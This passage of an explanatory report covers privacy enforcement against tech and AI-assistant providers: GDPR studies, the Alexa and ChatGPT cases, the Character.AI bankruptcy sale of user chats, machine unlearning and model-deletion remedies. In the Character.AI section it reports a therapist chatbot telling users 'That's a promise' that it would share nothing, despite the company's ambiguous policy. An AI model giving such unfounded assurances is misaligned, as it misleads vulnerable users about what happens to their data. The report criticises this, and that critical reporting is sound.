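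As with the FTC's orders, the companies that authorities punish are not a random sample, and a company in the news often improves for reasons other than the punishment, such as embarrassment or pressure from advertisers. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*, reviewed 125 studies of European data protection law and found that most used publicly available or self-reported data. Banners, trackers and privacy policies are easier to study than the databases behind them, but they are also what a company would improve first if it wanted to look compliant.

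Browser makers and app stores also restricted tracking in these years. Apple's Safari browser blocked more and more tracking from 2017, and Mozilla's Firefox began blocking many trackers by default in 2019. From April 2021 Apple required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps. Meta expected this to cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022, several times the €2.85 billion that Ireland fined its companies between 2021 and 2024. Researchers who compare data practices before and after enforcement in this period can easily attribute to a regulator a change that Apple caused. A comparison group helps only if Apple's change affected both groups equally, which may not be true of the United States and Europe because iPhones are more common in the United States than in most of Europe.

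The most important gap in the evidence concerns what companies do with data once they have it. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) explains that two tracking companies can match their records of the same person and then exchange data directly between their servers. Researchers monitoring a browser may see the matching, but they cannot see the exchange. The paper cites a study suggesting that browser monitoring may miss as many as 27% of the relationships between advertisers and trackers. If a website replaced four trackers with one company's server that passed the data to the other three, most research on trackers would count the change as an improvement, even though the same companies would still get the data.

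## What the record means for AI assistants

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Alexa and Grok are even harder for users to check than websites, because nearly everything happens on the provider's servers. With a website, researchers can at least see a tracker load in the browser. Users also tell an assistant things they would never type into a shopping site.

### What an assistant may hold

Assistants usually store conversations, which may include symptoms, family quarrels and drafts of resignation letters. Many also have a long-term memory, which saves short notes about the user, such as "has two children", and adds them to later conversations. If the user connects an email account or a folder of files, the assistant can copy passages from them into a conversation. Those passages often concern other people who never agreed to this, like the Facebook friends whose data Aleksandr Kogan's quiz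 app collected. Voice assistants also store recordings and often transcripts. The provider may have used any of this data to train its models.

| Data | What a user or researcher can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | The history shown in the account | Backup copies, staff access and later uses |
| Long-term memory | The saved notes, if the provider displays them | Other inferences about the user |
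| Connected email and files | The permissions the user granted | What the assistant copied and kept |
| Voice recordings | The recordings listed in the account, and when a device sends data | Transcripts, and copies used for training |
| Training data | Whether the model reproduces a known text | Whether it learned from a text it does not reproduce |

Training data is the hardest to delete. A language model consists of billions of numbers called parameters. During training, software gives the model a piece of text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error:

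new θ = θ − η × ∇ℓ(θ, x)

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for the text, ∇ℓ for the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η for the step size. Every later adjustment starts from parameters that x has already changed, so nobody can pick out the part that came from x. Deleting x from the provider's database does not change θ.

The only sure way to remove the effect is to retrain the model without x, which is very expensive. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes dividing the data among several separate models and combining their answers, so that a deletion request affects only one of them. With 20 models, one request means retraining a twentieth of the system. But 40 requests scattered at random would mean retraining about 87% of it, and combining many small models tends to make the answers worse.

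A single chat usually has a tiny effect, but not always. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues got an early OpenAI model, GPT-2, to reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training text. Such a test can prove that a model contains someone's data, but not that the data is absent.

### Small fines, and one that a court annulled

In May 2023 the US government accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely, and transcripts even after parents had asked it to delete the recordings. The FTC said the recordings were valuable for training because children speak differently from adults. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million, less than half an hour of its revenue. It also had to stop building or improving its products with voice data that people had asked it to delete. This ban matters more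 than the fine because it removes a reason to keep the recordings, though outsiders cannot check whether Amazon obeys it.

The settlement did not limit how much Alexa records. In March 2025 Amazon removed an option on some Echo speakers that let people use Alexa without sending the company their recordings, because Alexa's new AI features needed Amazon's servers. Amazon said fewer than 0.03% of customers had used the option.

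Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, moved much faster against ChatGPT. On March 20, 2023, a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data, according to the trade news site PPC Land. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about a month later, after adding privacy information, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

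The fine that followed achieved much less. In November 2024 the Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had not reported the bug to the regulator, had trained its models without a legal ground and had not checked users' ages. OpenAI objected that the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period. But OpenAI sold the same models everywhere, so its Italian revenue understates what it could gain from training on Italians' data.

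On March 18, 2026, a court in Rome annulled the fine and the campaign without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) explains that the court decided the case on which country's authority was in charge. When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI had no office in the EU, so any national authority could act. In February 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's new Irish company as its EU establishment. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before then. The court held that any unfinished case has to move to the new lead authority, and the Garante didn't finish its case until nine months after the Irish company was recognised.

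A company under investigation can therefore change its regulator by opening an office in another member state. PPC Land points out that OpenAI set up its Irish company four days after the bug. The court made no finding about OpenAI's motives, and a company with millions of European users had other reasons to want an office there. The ruling left the questions about training to the Irish regulator, three years after the Italian ban. The law may change before the regulator answers them, because the European Commission has proposed treating AI training as a legitimate interest. Canadian regulators, however, found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start.

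The Garante blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, in February 2023. In 2025 it fined the chatbot's American developer, Luka, €5 million, partly because the company had no legal ground for using people's data and no effective age check. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) overlooks this case when it describes the European record as one fine and "zero survivors". The Rome ruling does not protect a company without a recognised establishment in the EU.

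Ireland has achieved more by intervening early than by imposing fines. In August 2024 its data protection commission went to court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the assistant built by Elon Musk's company xAI. Within days, X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected since May. The commission opened a full inquiry into the training in April 2025.

In September 2025, the US FTC demanded information from seven companies with companion-style chatbots, including Meta, OpenAI, Snap and Character.AI. It asked mostly about harm to children, but also about how the companies use and share what people disclose in conversations. The FTC used a research power, so the inquiry cannot by itself lead to a penalty. The FTC's dispute with Meta could have more effect. Yuan and Swift (2026), in *US FTC fights Meta's fresh attempt to stop reopening*, report that a revised order might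 bar Meta from using minors' data to train AI or target advertising.

### Policies that can change without a broken promise

Providers have also changed their own rules. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, began asking consumers whether it could train on their chats, with the permission on by default. It keeps chats for up to five years if the user agrees and 30 days if the user refuses. In December 2025 Meta began using conversations with its AI assistant to personalise advertising in most countries. Both companies announced the change beforehand, so an American regulator would struggle to call it deceptive.

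A court can override a retention policy too. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The duty to keep new chats ended that September. In January 2026 another judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats, with identifying details removed. OpenAI had resisted both orders, so its users' privacy depended on the courts as well as on how trustworthy the company was.

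### Character.AI's chats go to auction

Character.AI let people talk to invented characters, some of which posed as therapists or doctors. The company stored every conversation on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). It had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on the service. It filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and offered its assets for sale free of existing claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

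Fines have little effect on a company in this position. A company with assets worth A cannot lose more than A, so the expected fine in Becker's condition is the chance of punishment multiplied by the smaller of F and A. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The winning bids for Character.AI's assets came to about $52 million, so a $1 billion fine would have cost the company no more than a $52 million one. Its creditors would have borne most of even a smaller fine, and the company had a duty to them to sell its assets for a good price.

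Character.AI's users had reason to think that nobody would sell their chats. The company's privacy policy said, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). But a Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies called the policy "ambiguous" because it suggested elsewhere that the company could sell at least some chats (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The ambiguity mattered because American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of customers' data mainly when the company promised in its privacy policy not to transfer it.

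The chatbot's replies were more reassuring than the policy. When the office tested it, the chatbot replied that it would share nothing "unless you give the okay". *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes the words "That's a promise" from a therapist character's reply. A language model can produce such a sentence whatever the company's policy is. A user in distress is unlikely to know this, and a regulator could reasonably treat the reply as a statement by the company.

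In early November, Character.AI published a draft sale contract that left out all nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia for the treatment of users' data (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). On November 14 the company chose a first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been formed in Delaware the day before and offered $10 million.

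Character.AI's signed sale contract required a court order letting users' chats move to the buyer without further consent and freeing the buyer from liability for past conversations. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that Character.AI's promises to the buyer about consent and age checks expired when the sale closed. Any new limits on the buyer therefore had to come from the court or the buyer itself.

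The company also asked to keep the bidder's financial backer secret. Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge approved the bid only on condition that the company name the backer, which turned out to be the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. Nguyen (2026) announced in *Keeping Kids Safe* that Oregon's attorney general had also secured a court-appointed watchdog to review the sale of chats.

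The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia then objected to the sale. The sale covered the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Constantin reports that the data included IP addresses, conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, and risk scores the company had assigned to some users. Duncan (2026) notes in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data.

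The attorneys general argued that state law barred the sale of sensitive chats and any chats users had created as minors. They wanted the court to exclude at least those chats from the sale, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.ai's app and ongoing business with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash (The News International, 2026, *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business*). Disney won a separate licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling user data "to a data buyer". It said the chats would move so that people could keep using their accounts, and that no accounts or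 data of under-18s would be transferred. The court was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

The company excluded under-18s within two weeks of the attorneys general's objection, which met one of their main demands. They probably deserve much of the credit, although the company did not give a reason. The exclusion does not cover children who gave a false age, because they have adult accounts, and it may not cover a user who wrote about self-harm at 17 and has since turned 18. Adults' conversations with therapist characters will move to the new owner.

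Even if the whole $32 million were for the chats, that would be only about $1.50 per American account. Many users would presumably have paid more than that to keep their conversations from being transferred, but nobody offered them that option.

Better terms are possible. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its co-founder Anne Wojcicki and a nonprofit research institute agreed to pay $305 million for its assets and accept new limits on the use of the data, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025).

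Character.AI could also have deleted minors' chats in 2025, when it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). Because it still held the chats a year later, the attorneys general needed to keep them out of the auction.

### Deleting the model

Leaving minors' accounts out of the sale does not remove the influence of their data from Character.AI's models, which the buyer is also getting. Jones argues that the company may have had no legal right to collect or use the data used to build those models, and wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew how the company had made them.

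A regulator that reached the same conclusion could order a company to delete its models. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage app, destroy face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. A year later it ordered Weight Watchers to destroy algorithms built from data that its weight-loss app had unlawfully collected from children.

Deletion is harder to apply to a large assistant, because unlawful data may be only a small part of its training. Suppose a model cost $500 million to train and 2% of the text was unlawful. If that text contributed in proportion, the company gained about $10 million from it, and deleting the model would cost fifty times as much. Under Becker's condition, deletion is the right penalty only if the chance of being caught is one in fifty. It would also take the model away from innocent customers, so a regulator may hesitate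 to order it.

A milder order could let the provider keep the model until its next version, which it would have to train without the unlawful data. Leading providers replace their models often, so the delay could be short. But a company can train a new model on an old one's answers, which could preserve some of what the old model learned. The order would have to forbid this, and someone would have to inspect the training files to check.

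The FTC seems to be moving away from model deletion. In March 2026 Mark Meador, one of its two remaining commissioners, called deleting data and algorithms one of "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). On the same day the agency announced a settlement with the dating app OkCupid and Match Group Americas over allegedly deceptive uses of data. The companies paid nothing and did not have to delete any data. Disney's $10 million settlement over children's videos did not require deletion either.

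Two settlements do not establish a policy, and Meador said no options had been ruled out. He also reasonably argued that a remedy has to solve the problem, which deletion may not do when a company's only offence was a misleading notice. But the FTC usually cannot fine a first offence. If it also stops ordering deletion, a provider that trains a model on data it obtained by deception could pay nothing and keep the model.

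### Questions to ask about a provider

A user choosing an assistant, or a business buying one for its staff, can ask what the provider promises, who checks that it keeps those promises, what the checker can see, what the provider would lose by breaking a promise, and whether the provider needs to hold the data at all. Grok is a useful example because X, the platform that supplies much of its data, has been under an FTC order since before Grok existed.

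An assistant's replies about its own privacy are unreliable, so any privacy promise has to come from the published terms. In its help pages, X reserves the right to share users' public posts and their conversations with Grok with xAI for training. It does this by default for American accounts, according to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026), though users can turn it off in their settings. X discloses this, but it promises very little to someone who never opens the settings. Buyers should also look for a clause on what happens to chats if the provider is sold or goes bankrupt.

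The FTC order that X is trying to end requires an outside assessor to review X's privacy program every two years. If X succeeds, new state laws on AI audits will not replace these reviews. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but that law is mainly about catastrophic risks, so a developer could pass an audit without anyone asking what it does with users' chats.

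An assessment is worth little if the assessor sees only policies. A good test for Grok would be to take a random sample of users who had opted out of training and search xAI's training files for their conversations. Much of what X's assessor found is redacted, so users cannot tell whether anyone has done this. Apple has tried a different approach with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some of its AI requests. It publishes the servers' software for researchers to inspect, and a user's device is designed not to send data to a server running any other software.

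How much a broken promise would cost X depends partly on whether the FTC grants its petition to cancel the order. If it does, X would again count as a first offender under federal law, although states and European authorities could still penalise it. A business customer can add to the cost by writing a fixed payment for misuse into its contract with a provider. That helps only if the provider can still pay when the money is due, so a buyer should be more cautious about a struggling start-up's promises than a profitable company's.

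A provider that doesn't keep conversations protects its users even if all its other safeguards fail. If someone sends an assistant ten messages a day, a provider that deletes messages after 30 days stores about 300 of them at a time, while one that keeps them for five years eventually stores more than 18,000. Some providers offer business customers a service that stores no conversations, and many consumer assistants have a temporary mode with a short retention period.

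Grok's users can opt out of having their conversations used for training and can delete old ones, but leaving out personal details protects them better. Someone who wants help understanding a hospital letter can remove the name, address and patient number before pasting it in, and the explanation will be just as useful.
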